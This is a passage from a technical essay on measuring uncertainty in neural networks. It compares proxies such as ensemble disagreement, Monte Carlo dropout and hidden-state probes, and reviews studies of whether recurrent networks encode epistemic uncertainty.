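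For numerical predictions, a network can output both a mean and a variance, and researchers usually treat this learned variance as aleatoric uncertainty. But the variance reflects errors in the mean as well as noise, and it can also be too small. A large network that memorises its training examples has almost no error on them, so it may learn a variance close to zero even if the data is noisy.

Prediction error compares the forecast with what happened. Surprise is one version, and squared distance is another. Some researchers treat a large error as a sign of ignorance, but if outcomes have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and the network predicts $\hat m$, the average squared error is

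$$\sigma^2 + (m - \hat m)^2,$$

and only the second term comes from ignorance. A network can also learn to predict its own error before the outcome arrives. This makes the number available earlier but leaves both terms in it.

Distance from the training data is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, on the assumption that a network is most ignorant about inputs unlike those it trained on. Researchers often measure the distance between hidden states, so this proxy can itself be a hidden-state signal. The Mahalanobis distance of a state $h$ from an average training state $\mu$ is

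$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training states vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, with no correlation between the two. A step of 5 then counts as a distance of 5 in the narrow direction but only 0.5 in the wide one.

Distance doesn't depend on the answers in the training data, and may not depend on how many there were. Of the two yes-or-no questions described earlier, one appeared twice in training and the other 2,000 times. Both are at distance zero from their nearest training example, though a Bayesian would be far more ignorant about the rarer question. But a blurred photograph may be far from the training data even if the network still classifies it correctly.

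### Proxies that need more than one set of predictions

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. If each member plays the part of a candidate model in the entropy decomposition, the epistemic term measures the ensemble disagreement. If one member gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the averaged forecast has 1 bit of entropy and each member's forecast has 0.469, so the disagreement is 0.531 bits. If both members say one half, the disagreement is zero. (In world models, researchers can compare the members' predictions of the next hidden state instead.)

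Ensemble members with the same architecture and training data may agree because they share a mistake. They may also disagree because of noise. If each member estimates an average from its own $n$ readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the estimates vary across members with variance $\sigma^2/n$, so either more noise or less data increases their disagreement.

Part of this response to noise is correct, since a noisy average really is harder to learn. How large it should be depends on the measure. For an ideal Bayesian who knows $\sigma$ and starts with no idea of the average, the variance of the belief after $n$ readings is also $\sigma^2/n$. But the mutual information between the average and the next reading is

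$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac1n\right),$$

which doesn't contain $\sigma$ at all. With ten readings, tripling $\sigma$ multiplies the epistemic variance by nine and leaves the mutual information at 0.069 bits.

Ensembles multiply the compute needed for training. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by getting a spread of forecasts from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at every step. In the Monte Carlo version, researchers leave it on after training, run the same input many times, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani justified this in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference over the weights.

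One problem with the approximation is that the researcher chooses the dropout rate. Ten times as much data with the same frequencies gives the same average loss for every setting of the weights. So if the dropout rate and any penalty on the size of the weights stay the same relative to that average, the best weights and the spread of the forecasts also stay the same, even though a Bayesian's epistemic uncertainty would have fallen about tenfold.

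Random network distillation uses two networks. The target has random weights that never change. The predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on inputs the agent has seen, and its error on an input is the proxy. Because the target is a fixed function, its outputs contain no noise, and the predictor's error should fall wherever it has trained enough. The error therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is.

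*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes a strong claim for random network distillation, and the equivalence is plausible in some settings. In the Kalman filter, for example, the agent's uncertainty depended on how many rewards it had received and not on their values, and a measure of familiarity can capture that. But if an agent has met two inputs equally often and one has much noisier outcomes, the agent should be less sure of that input's average outcome. Random network distillation cannot register this difference because it never uses the outcomes.

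| Proxy | Computation | Usual reading | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Entropy of one forecast | Predictive | Temperature and other causes of miscalibration |
| Learned variance | Extra output, trained together with the mean | Aleatoric | Errors in the mean; memorised training data |
| Prediction error | Forecast compared with the outcome | Surprise, or ignorance | Noise; the luck of a single outcome |
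| Ensemble disagreement | Entropy of the average forecast minus the members' average entropy | Epistemic | Noise, when data is scarce; shared mistakes; shared pretraining |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread of forecasts over runs with random units switched off | Epistemic | Dropout rate; how close the forecast is to 0 or 1 |
| Distance from training data | For example, Mahalanobis distance between hidden states | Epistemic | Harmless changes to the input; anything the hidden state discards |
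| Random network distillation | Error in reproducing a fixed random network | Epistemic | Size and training of the predictor; an endless supply of new inputs |

### The noisy television

Confusing these proxies can ruin an agent's behaviour. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents often reward exploration using prediction error, which is high in places the agent doesn't yet understand but also wherever outcomes are random. Suppose every room in a maze has a picture that never changes, chosen from 1,024 equally likely ones. One room also has a television that shows a new random picture, again one of 1,024, whenever the agent presses a button. A new room gives 10 bits of surprise on the first visit and none afterwards. The television gives 10 bits at every press, so an agent rewarded for surprise will end up in front of it.

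In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) wanted to reward the divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's model, which is the average surprise minus the entropy of the true process. The agent doesn't know that entropy, so one of their rewards leaves it out and uses surprise alone. When the model is perfect, the divergence is zero, but the average reward still equals the entropy of the process, so the agent does best by seeking the noisiest transitions. Achiam and Sastry argue that this may not matter in practice, provided the agent finds the task's real rewards before its model is fully trained.

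Their other reward is learning progress, or how much better the current model predicts an observation than the model from a few updates earlier. It fades once the model stops changing. But surprise was the more reliable reward in their experiments. Learning progress over a single update did well on two simulated control tasks but poorly on others. On one task, the model converged so quickly that the reward was exactly zero. These control tasks all had deterministic dynamics, so they had no source of random observations, such as a noisy television, for an agent to get stuck on.

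Disagreement between models avoids the trap in principle because it depends on what the models have yet to learn. Before its first visit to a room, an ideal Bayesian agent has 10 bits of epistemic uncertainty about the picture. If it starts with a uniform belief about how often the television shows each picture, its epistemic uncertainty about the television's next picture is only 0.61 bits. After 10,000 presses, that uncertainty falls to about 0.07 bits, while surprise still averages about 10. An agent rewarded for epistemic uncertainty would therefore explore the rooms first and use the television less and less. An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement would do the same only if the ensemble's members all came to predict the same frequencies, and they may not if each memorises different noise.

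The reward from random network distillation also fades if the television has a limited number of pictures, since all of them become familiar. Random static that never repeats keeps supplying new inputs, so the reward fades only if the predictor generalises from old static to new.

Agents that plan with a learned model face the same danger. Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, studied PILCO, a system that learns tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. PILCO considers the total uncertainty in its predicted costs, so it could favour policies whose results are merely noisy. Lines split the variance of the cost into its aleatoric and epistemic parts and found that when PILCO learned efficiently, it chose policies with a high ratio of epistemic to total variance.

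### Do the estimates separate in practice?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over forecasts, which the entropy decomposition can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. The two estimates ranked the images in much the same order. Their rank correlations on ImageNet were between 0.78 and 0.99, depending on the method, and on CIFAR-10 they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

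Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, which makes them less familiar too. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this scarcity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

They also compared the methods with outside standards. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used disagreement among people who had labelled the same image, and almost every method's correlation with it was between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether a method gave higher scores to corrupted images than to ordinary ones. Mahalanobis distance did best on this test and had no correlation with the human disagreement. Its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15.

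That pairing is promising, but Mahalanobis distance succeeded only in a limited setting. It was the only method trained on corruptions of the same severity as the test images, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. Another method that uses the density of hidden states was the worst at detecting corrupted images, with an AUROC of 0.675.

In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) object that a correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is weak evidence of failure, because accurate estimates would also be correlated if ambiguous images were less familiar. The researchers change one cause at a time. In one experiment, they train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty. In the other, they scramble between 0% and 100% of the labels, which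 should affect only aleatoric uncertainty. They then correlate each estimate with the resulting loss of accuracy, which they use as a stand-in for the true uncertainty.

Their overall score averages four errors. Two measure how far each estimate's correlation with its own cause falls short of 1, and two measure how far its correlation with the other cause is from 0. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. Using total uncertainty for both estimates could make all four correlations 1 and give a score of $(0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. Estimates from the entropy decomposition averaged between 0.36 and 0.46 over four datasets, so they separated the causes to some extent. A method based on variances averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, no better than using total uncertainty for both.

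It is still unclear which method best separates the two kinds of uncertainty. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that ensembles did, and de Jong and colleagues also recommend them. But in de Jong and colleagues' results, Flipout, which samples random changes to the weights, had the lowest average score.

The epistemic estimate can work well. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, it had a correlation of about 0.97 with the effect of less data and 0.015 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate failed, as its correlation with the effect of less data was 0.947 in absolute value. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it usually rose as the dataset grew. One likely reason is that networks with few training images memorise them and become too confident.

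However, some of these "failures" may be correct behaviour. Agent B's estimate of its coin's randomness also rose over twenty balanced tosses, even though its updating was ideal. The variance-based method's epistemic estimate correlated with the effect of label noise at above 0.725, but an ideal Bayesian's epistemic variance also rises with noise.

De Jong and colleagues got a more worrying result when they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network. The copies hardly disagreed, and both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9. Researchers who work with large language models can seldom afford several pretraining runs, so their ensembles are likely to share pretrained weights too. De Jong and colleagues also caution that their scores concern averages over a dataset, so a method that scores well may still mislabel individual images.

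Some newer work still omits the cross-checks. *JANUS* (2026) reports that its epistemic estimate fell by 47% as the training set grew, and that its aleatoric estimate rose by 190% where the researchers had scrambled labels. It presents these results as validation, but an estimate of total uncertainty might also fall with more data and rise with scrambled labels. *JUCAL* (2026) does report how both estimates respond to more data. In one version, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets, while the aleatoric one usually showed no systematic fall. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of label noise as the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric one. It treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

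### Dropout variance in a Markov chain

*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) describes a case in which a supposed proxy for epistemic uncertainty tracked aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers trained a network, modelled on theories of prediction in the brain, to predict short videos. They then fine-tuned it on frames that each showed a white patch in one of four corners. The patch moved according to a Markov chain, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next. From the top left corner, for example, it moved to the top right or the bottom left with equal probability, so its next position had 1 bit of entropy.

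With dropout left on, the variance of the network's predictions rose with the entropy of the true transition. Gütlin and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo dropout can quantify their network's uncertainty, which may be true for predictive uncertainty. But the transition entropy is aleatoric by construction, and researchers usually interpret dropout variance as epistemic. The network trained on 1,152 transitions, an average of 288 per corner. An ideal Bayesian with 288 examples of a corner would have less than 0.01 bits of epistemic uncertainty about what follows it.

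Dropout can make a forecast vary more simply because its probability is closer to 0.5. Many networks compute a probability $p$ by passing a score through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid. If dropout shifts the score by a small amount $\delta$, the probability shifts by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.25\,\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ but only $0.0099\,\delta$ at $p = 0.99$, so the same variation in the scores causes more than 600 times as much variance in the more uncertain forecast, regardless of the amount of training data. The same effect can increase disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

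The experiment used a single training set, so it can't show whether dropout variance would also have responded to ignorance. Testing this would have required varying the amount of data separately from the entropy.

### A crossed test for hidden-state signals

The same problem affects a probe's output and the size of a state update. If either rises with noise, it could be tracking predictive uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or average surprise. De Jong and colleagues vary noise and the amount of data in separate experiments. For an agent that receives observations in sequence, the particular observation it receives also matters. No published study appears to cross all three factors, so the following design is a proposal.

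Researchers can train a network on many cues, each identifying a particular random device, such as a coin. They can vary how spread out the device's outcomes are, how often its cue appears in training, and which outcome the network is given when tested. Three levels of noise, three amounts of data and two outcomes make 18 combinations. They can record the signal before and after the outcome, then retrain the network with the cues reassigned to different devices, so that the appearance of a cue can't explain the result.

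Changing one factor without the others takes some care. Changing the noise usually changes the surprise too, but not always. A head from a fair coin is exactly as surprising as a blank screen from the machine whose screen is blank half the time and shows a random picture otherwise, though the machine's forecast has far more entropy. Comparing these two outcomes varies the noise and keeps the surprise fixed. Comparing a head with a tail from a 99% coin varies the surprise and keeps the forecast fixed. Comparing fair coins whose cues appeared twice and 2,000 times varies the amount of data, and also keeps the forecast fixed if the network has learned to predict one half for both.

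| If the signal tracks | More noise, same surprise | Less training data, same forecast | Less likely outcome, same forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | Rises | No change | No change |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Rises | No change | No change |
| Ignorance left by training | Little change in bits; may rise as a variance | Rises | No change |
| Surprise | No change | No change | Rises |

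The aleatoric row refers to the true randomness of the device. If the signal instead tracks an ideal learner's estimate of that randomness, it should fall slightly when data is scarce, because total uncertainty is fixed and the epistemic part is larger. The last column assumes that the device never changes and that the network learns almost nothing about it from one more outcome. One could test for ignorance about the situation by adding a fourth factor, the number of outcomes the network has already seen in the episode.

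Existing test sets separate some of these factors. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) uses Dirty-MNIST, in which ambiguous handwritten digits stand for aleatoric uncertainty and pictures of clothes stand for epistemic uncertainty. No picture there is meant to be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. In a test with a noisy curve, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) gives the noisier regions half as many samples, so a difference in the estimate between regions might come from the noise or from the number of samples. Combinations of the factors matter because the factors interact. When the noise variance goes from 1 to 9, an epistemic variance of $\sigma^2/n$ rises by 0.8 with ten readings but by only 0.008 with a thousand.

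### Is the probe reading uncertainty at all?

A probe might pass such a test by recognising the cues. A weighted sum with 4,096 weights can match any values on up to 4,096 hidden states, provided that no state is a weighted sum of the others. To check for this with a control task, the researcher replaces each cue's true uncertainty with an arbitrary value, which stays the same whenever the cue appears, and trains a second, identical probe on those values. If the second probe predicts the arbitrary values as well as the first predicts the real ones, the first probe's success shows only that the hidden state identifies the cues. Testing the first probe on cues that were not in its training set also helps.

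A probe may also repeat information already in the network's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much this matters for language models. The probes took weighted sums of hidden states from the middle layers and learned to predict whether the loss on the next token (its surprise) would be higher than expected. Carmichael calculated the expected loss from two numbers, the probability of the model's most likely token and the length of the hidden-state vector, and computed the rank correlation between the probe's output and the actual loss with and without controlling for them.

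In GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, they removed 60.3% of it on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. So ordinary output confidence may account for more than half of what a naive probe seems to detect.

The highest probability does not fully summarise a forecast. It is one half for both the fair coin and the machine with the blank screen, though their entropies differ. When Carmichael also controlled for the output's entropy, the correlation for GPT-2 fell to 0.211. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden states, and controlled for its predictions along with the original two numbers. A correlation of 0.140 remained, so the middle layer contained some information that this network had not recovered from the last one. Probes trained on shuffled labels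 scored only 0.014, which makes a chance result unlikely. Shuffling labels is a weaker check than a control task, because it gives the probe no consistent values to memorise.

If a model's forecasts are calibrated within each hidden state, their entropy equals the average surprise, so no probe on the state could predict the loss better than the entropy does. If a correlation between the hidden state and the loss survives a complete control for entropy, the state must therefore be tracking errors in the forecast rather than chance. Carmichael's statistical controls are not complete, however. The experiment also did not vary how much training data lay behind each forecast, so any errors could come from what the network failed to learn in training or from poor use of what it did learn.

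The signal also differs between models. Among nine models in the Pythia family, the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had controlled correlations of about 0.10, while the other six had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.297 early in training but lost most of the signal as its predictions improved. Carmichael describes this as training erasing the signal. The output may instead have come to use the information, since a probe could add nothing to forecasts that already made full use of the hidden states. Where the signal survives, it can help find errors. A probe trained on Wikipedia text that flagged 20% of answers to questions caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed.

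Even a signal that survives these controls may not affect the model's forecasts. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state, as Balcells and colleagues did with belief states. The two coins suggest an experiment for ignorance, though this is also only a proposal. In the network that receives a cue for either a fair coin or a coin of unknown bias, researchers would replace the part of the state that records "fair" with the part that records "unknown". The forecast for the first toss should stay at one half, but after a head, the forecast for the next toss should be two thirds instead of one half. A replacement of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. If the forecast for the first toss also changes, the intervention has altered more than the network's record of its own ignorance.

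## What do the states of recurrent networks track?

Recurrent networks are a good place to start testing this account because they carry all their information about past inputs in one hidden state. Researchers can train a network on sequences from a process they designed, calculate what an ideal learner would believe at each step, and look for that belief in the state. A network trained to predict these sequences should record its ignorance about the situation, because its later forecasts would be worse without that information.

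### Precision in a changing environment

Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction in stochastic, changing, and structured environments*, trained small networks to predict sequences of ones and zeros. Each sequence had a hidden probability of ones. At every step, this probability had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The networks had 11 recurrent units and learned only to predict the next symbol. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on new sequences.

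Their main design was the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Some of a GRU's activations act as gates, which multiply other activations to control how much of its old value each unit keeps. On a scale where chance is 0% and an ideal Bayesian learner is 100%, the gated networks averaged 99%. Networks of the same size without gates scored 5.5 points lower.

The ideal learner's ignorance about the situation is the spread of its belief about the hidden probability. Foucault and Meyniel measured this as precision, the negative logarithm of the belief's standard deviation. They fitted a linear probe to each network's 11 units and tested it on held-out data. For the gated networks, the probe's output had a median correlation of 0.82 with the ideal learner's precision, even though the networks were never trained to estimate precision.

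Precision is useful for prediction because it determines how far a forecast should move. The effective learning rate is the change in the forecast divided by the error that prompted it. Take a coin whose bias $\theta$ never changes, and let $p$ be the current forecast of heads. After a head, Bayes' rule moves the forecast to $p + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/p$. The error was $1-p$, so the learning rate is

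$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)},$$

and it is the same after a tail. The denominator is the predictive variance and the numerator is the epistemic part of it. As in the Kalman filter, then, the learning rate is the epistemic share of the variance. For agent B, which starts with a uniform belief about its coin, the rate is $\tfrac13$ on the first toss and $\tfrac1{23}$ after ten heads and ten tails. (If the bias can change, the formula needs a small correction, because the possibility of a change pulls every forecast towards one half.)

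The gated networks followed this pattern. When the probe's reading of precision was low, the learning rate at the next step tended to be high, with a median correlation of −0.79. For the ideal learner, the correlation was −0.88.

These correlations don't yet show that the state records ignorance separately from the forecast, because beliefs tend to be narrower when the forecast is close to 0 or 1. Agent B's belief has a standard deviation of 0.077 after ten heads in a row, compared with 0.139 after five heads and five tails. A probe could therefore estimate precision fairly well by recovering only how extreme the forecast is.

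Something like this seems to have happened in the networks without gates. The median mutual information between the probe's output and the forecast was 5.2 for these networks, 0.7 for the gated networks and 0.6 for the ideal learner. The gated networks could make the same forecast with different precisions, and they updated more when precision was lower. Since the forecast probability of a one or a zero determines its entropy, the probe on the gated networks must have been decoding something other than predictive uncertainty.

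Foucault and Meyniel also changed the networks' activations in a direction that altered the probe's reading of precision but left the current forecast the same. In the gated networks, this intervention changed the learning rate at the next step as the theory predicts. It had no such effect in networks that lacked gates, connections between different units, or trained recurrent weights. The intervention is similar to the one proposed earlier for the two-coin network, and the results are good evidence that the gated networks use the epistemic uncertainty recorded in their states.

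A second environment had two hidden probabilities, one for the symbol after a 0 and one for the symbol after a 1. Only one of them affects the next forecast, but both matter for later forecasts. The probes recovered the ideal estimates of both probabilities with a median correlation of 0.97, and the precisions of those estimates with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76. So the networks tracked their uncertainty about a probability even when that probability did not affect the next symbol.

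In a third environment, the two probabilities changed at the same time. A surprisingly long run of ones there suggests that the probability after a 0 has changed too, although the run contains no zeros. Gated networks trained in this environment revised their forecast for the unobserved case more than those trained on independent changes. They learned this even though it made very little difference to their overall performance.

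Networks without gates can still perform well, reaching 97.6% of the ideal with 1,000 units. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Foucault and Meyniel estimated that matching 11 gated units would take more than 10,000 ungated ones.

The ideal learner in these experiments knew the rules that generated the sequences and was ignorant only of the situation. The researchers also did not vary how much training data supported different forecasts. The results therefore don't show whether the states also contain signs of ignorance that remains after training.

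Mikulik and colleagues made a related comparison in 2020, for agents that face a new task in each episode. According to Lambrechts and colleagues, it showed that the hidden state and the ideal agent's summary of the history could each be mapped into the other with little discrepancy. A probe tests only the mapping from the state to the summary. If the state can also be reconstructed from the summary, it can't contain much else.

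### Agents trained on value

An agent trained on reward needs to remember only what affects its choices, so we have less reason to expect a full belief state in it than in a predictor.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor of length 50 to a junction, where treasure lies on one side. A signal at the start indicates which side, and the agent has to remember it. As the networks learned, the mutual information between their hidden states and the ideal belief states increased. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits obtained the maximum reward.

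However, those 6.5 bits are only information about the agent's position. Movement in this maze is deterministic, so the ideal belief puts all its probability on one position and has no uncertainty for the network to track. In a version where the agent sometimes moves in a random direction, the belief is uncertain, and the network's information about the belief was still correlated with reward, at 0.55.

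Mutual information with a belief also doesn't reveal which aspect of the belief the state contains. These networks lost information about irrelevant variables that drifted at random and reached the agent through noisy readings. By the Kalman filter, the variance of the ideal belief about such a variable depends only on the number of readings, not on their values. It is 0.5 after the first reading and 0.6 after the second, and it settles at 0.618. Almost all the lost information must therefore have been about the values of the variables, and very little about how uncertain the agent should have been.

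*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto et al., 2023) uses a task in which the uncertainty changes over time. An odour signals a reward that arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, but on 10% of trials the reward never comes. Right after the odour, an ideal observer assigns a 10% probability to no reward coming. If the reward still hasn't come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, this probability is $0.1/(0.1+0.45)$, or 18%. It passes 50% by the time nine in ten would have arrived, and reaches 100% after 2.8 seconds. At these four points, the entropy of the belief about whether a reward is coming is 0.469 bits, 0.684 bits, almost 1 bit and zero.

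The researchers trained GRU networks to predict future reward from the sequence of odours and rewards. The ideal belief covered 25 states, representing stages in the waiting periods, while the networks had to output only one number, the value. Even so, a linear readout of the 50 hidden units explained 67% of the variance in the ideal beliefs. In an easier version of the task, in which the reward always came, it explained 61%.

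The same readout explained 41% and 38% of the variance before the networks were trained. A random recurrent network keeps traces of its recent inputs, and a probe can combine those traces into a belief that the network never uses. Untrained networks with more units gave more belief-like readouts. The rise from 41% to 67% is therefore the fair measure of what training added. A high probe score on a very large network means little without an untrained network for comparison.

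Hennig and colleagues also found that networks with only two hidden units could estimate value accurately, although the beliefs were much harder to read from these networks. An agent can therefore do well on this task without representing the whole belief.

The networks' most reliable sign of training was how their hidden state moved over time. After an odour, the ideal belief may take 2.8 seconds to return to the resting state in which the agent waits for the next odour. After a reward, it returns sooner. In every trained 50-unit network, the hidden state also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, which was not true of the untrained networks.

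Later researchers, including Shai and colleagues and Balcells and colleagues, have looked for belief states in transformers and language models. For agents trained on reward, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the hidden state needs to contain only the part of the belief that determines the best action. In their theory, this part is the gradient of the value function, or how much the expected future cost would change if the environment's state were slightly different.

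Their simplest case under partial observation is a system with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. If $\hat{x}$ is the Kalman filter's estimate of the environment's state, the hidden state can be

$$h = P\hat{x},$$

where the matrix $P$ depends on the dynamics and the costs. This $h$ contains the estimate but not its variance. The agent can still act optimally, because the variance doesn't depend on what the sensors report and doesn't alter the best action. So a hidden state can be ideal for control and tell a probe nothing about how uncertain the agent should be.

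The theory describes what a state could contain, but training doesn't necessarily produce such a state. In a stabilisation task, Leeftink and colleagues found that the hidden states of most networks trained on reward alone contained no more of this gradient than a linear probe could recover from the environment's state. Nearly all contained more once the researchers added a loss that trained the hidden state to match the gradient.

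### The size of the state update

The signals discussed so far come from the hidden state at a single time step. A simpler signal is the size of the state update, $|h_t - h_{t-1}|$, which requires no probe. A large update does not necessarily mean that the network was surprised or is now uncertain.

The Kalman filter shows why such a reading is ambiguous. Suppose a hidden state contained only the filter's estimate of an average reward. Each new reward would change the state by

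$$\Delta h = \alpha \times \text{error},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and so the epistemic share of the predictive variance. An error of 3 with a learning rate of $\tfrac13$ produces an update of 1, and so does an error of 2 with a learning rate of $\tfrac12$. The size of the update therefore depends both on how wrong the forecast was and on how ignorant the agent was beforehand. It also says nothing about how uncertain the agent is afterwards, because that variance doesn't depend on the reward.

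A further complication in trained networks is that the hidden state also changes whenever the input does. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, measured how much this matters. They converted 700 compositions by Bach into sequences of tokens, each a list of 12 ones and zeros showing which notes of the scale are sounding. They then added Gaussian noise and trained GRU networks to recover the current notes, not to predict later ones. They trained five networks for each combination of 14 noise levels and six network sizes, 420 in all.

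After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear readout to predict the next token from the hidden state. For a network with 64 units and a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the readout predicted better than a model that saw the current notes without noise. The state must therefore have contained information from earlier in the piece that helped predict what came next. Networks of this size gave the same result at noise levels from 0.15 to 0.4.

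Gupta and Tabas explain the lower limit by calculating how often a single noisy observation would reveal all 12 notes. If each note is equally likely to be on or off and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability is $\Phi(1/2\sigma)^{12}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\sigma = 0.15$, it is above 99%, so remembering earlier notes hardly helps. At $\sigma = 0.4$, it is about 26%. With much more noise than that, the network can't learn the structure of the music from its observations.

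To see whether state updates reflect prediction error, Gupta and Tabas compared the squared size of each update with the squared distance between the notes that occurred and the notes the readout had predicted at that step. In one composition, BWV 111, the correlation between the two was 0.85 for the 64-unit network at a noise level of 0.25.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because even a network with no memory could produce a correlation of 1. Suppose the network copies its input with almost no noise, and a readout predicts that the next notes will be the same as the current ones. The prediction error and the state update are then both equal to the change in the notes. Yet the update only reflects the new input, and would be the same if nobody had fitted a readout.

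Gupta and Tabas therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains after removing the linear effect of a third quantity. Here the third quantity was the size of the change in the notes. Let $r$ be the raw correlation between the squared prediction error and the squared update, and let $a$ and $b$ be the correlations of the error and the update with the squared change in the notes. The partial correlation is

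$$\frac{r - ab}{\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}}.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the error and the update each have a correlation of 0.9 with the change in the notes. If the raw correlation between error and update is 0.85, their partial correlation is $(0.85 - 0.81)/0.19 = 0.21$. If each had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the notes instead, the partial correlation would be only 0.02. The raw correlation can therefore be high even when updates have almost no specific link to prediction error.

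At a noise level of 0.25, the partial correlation for the 64-unit network was positive in all 140 test compositions. Averaged over the compositions, it peaked at 0.29 at a noise level of 0.4 and had fallen below 0.1 by a noise level of 1.2. At a correlation of 0.29, prediction error accounts for about 8% of the variance in updates that remains after controlling for the change in the notes. The raw correlation of 0.85 comes from a single composition at a different noise level, so the difference between it and 0.29 isn't due only to controlling for the change in the notes.

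The dependence on noise makes sense. With little noise, the network can pass the input forward, and its state changes when the notes do. With too much, the update follows neither the notes nor the prediction error. A wrong prediction has its own effect on the state only at intermediate noise levels, where the network relies enough on context. In larger networks, the effect appears over a wider range of noise levels. The 8-unit networks are an exception because they show substantial partial correlations at every noise level, and Gupta and Tabas find them hard to interpret. These networks have fewer units than there are notes, so they may compress the input in a way that a linear control doesn't capture.

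The control seems sound. Gupta and Tabas also tried controlling for exactly which notes had changed, and for the numbers of notes that started and stopped, and the results changed by less than 0.02.

The remaining correlation might still not reflect a response to surprise. If the readout gives a note a probability $p$ and is calibrated, the squared error for that note averages $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. Errors are therefore larger on average in passages that are hard to predict. If the network's updates are also larger throughout such passages, they will correlate with prediction error even if they don't depend on whether a particular prediction was right. Separating surprise from predictive uncertainty would require also controlling for the readout's expected error. Without that control, the partial correlation could reflect either or both.

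Gupta and Tabas also tried to decode the prediction error for each note from the hidden state. For 64-unit networks at noise levels from 0.15 to just below 0.6, a linear probe on the state did better than one on the current and previous observations. The state therefore contains information about the error. But if the state held the current notes and the earlier forecast, a probe could calculate the error by subtraction even if the network never does.

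### Do large updates mark lasting uncertainty?

A task with both change points and oddballs can separate surprise from the uncertainty that follows it. Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues trained recurrent agents on such a task in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A hidden helicopter drops bags, and the agent earns reward by moving a bucket to where the next bag will land. Bags usually fall near the helicopter, with a standard deviation of 20 units. In the change-point condition, the helicopter has a 12.5% chance on each trial of moving to a random position between 0 and 300. In the oddball condition, the helicopter drifts slowly, with a standard deviation of 7.5 units per trial, and each bag has a 12.5% chance of landing at a random position unrelated to the helicopter.

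A bag that lands far from the expected place is about equally surprising in both conditions. If we divide the range into intervals of 10 units, the probability of any one distant interval is $0.125 \times 10/300$, which gives 7.9 bits of surprise. But an ideal learner draws different conclusions from the bag in each condition. The table gives the learner's uncertainty about the helicopter's position when it forecasts the next bag. We assume that eight bags have fallen since the last change point, that the learner in the oddball condition has seen a long run of ordinary bags, and that the next bag brings no further change or oddball.

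| | Change-point condition | Oddball condition |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at a distant bag | 7.9 bits | 7.9 bits |
| Learning rate for that bag | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Standard deviation for the helicopter's position, before the distant bag | 7 units | 13 units |
| The same, after the distant bag | 20 units | 15 units |
| Learning rate for the next ordinary bag | 0.5, up from 0.11 | 0.37, up from 0.31 |

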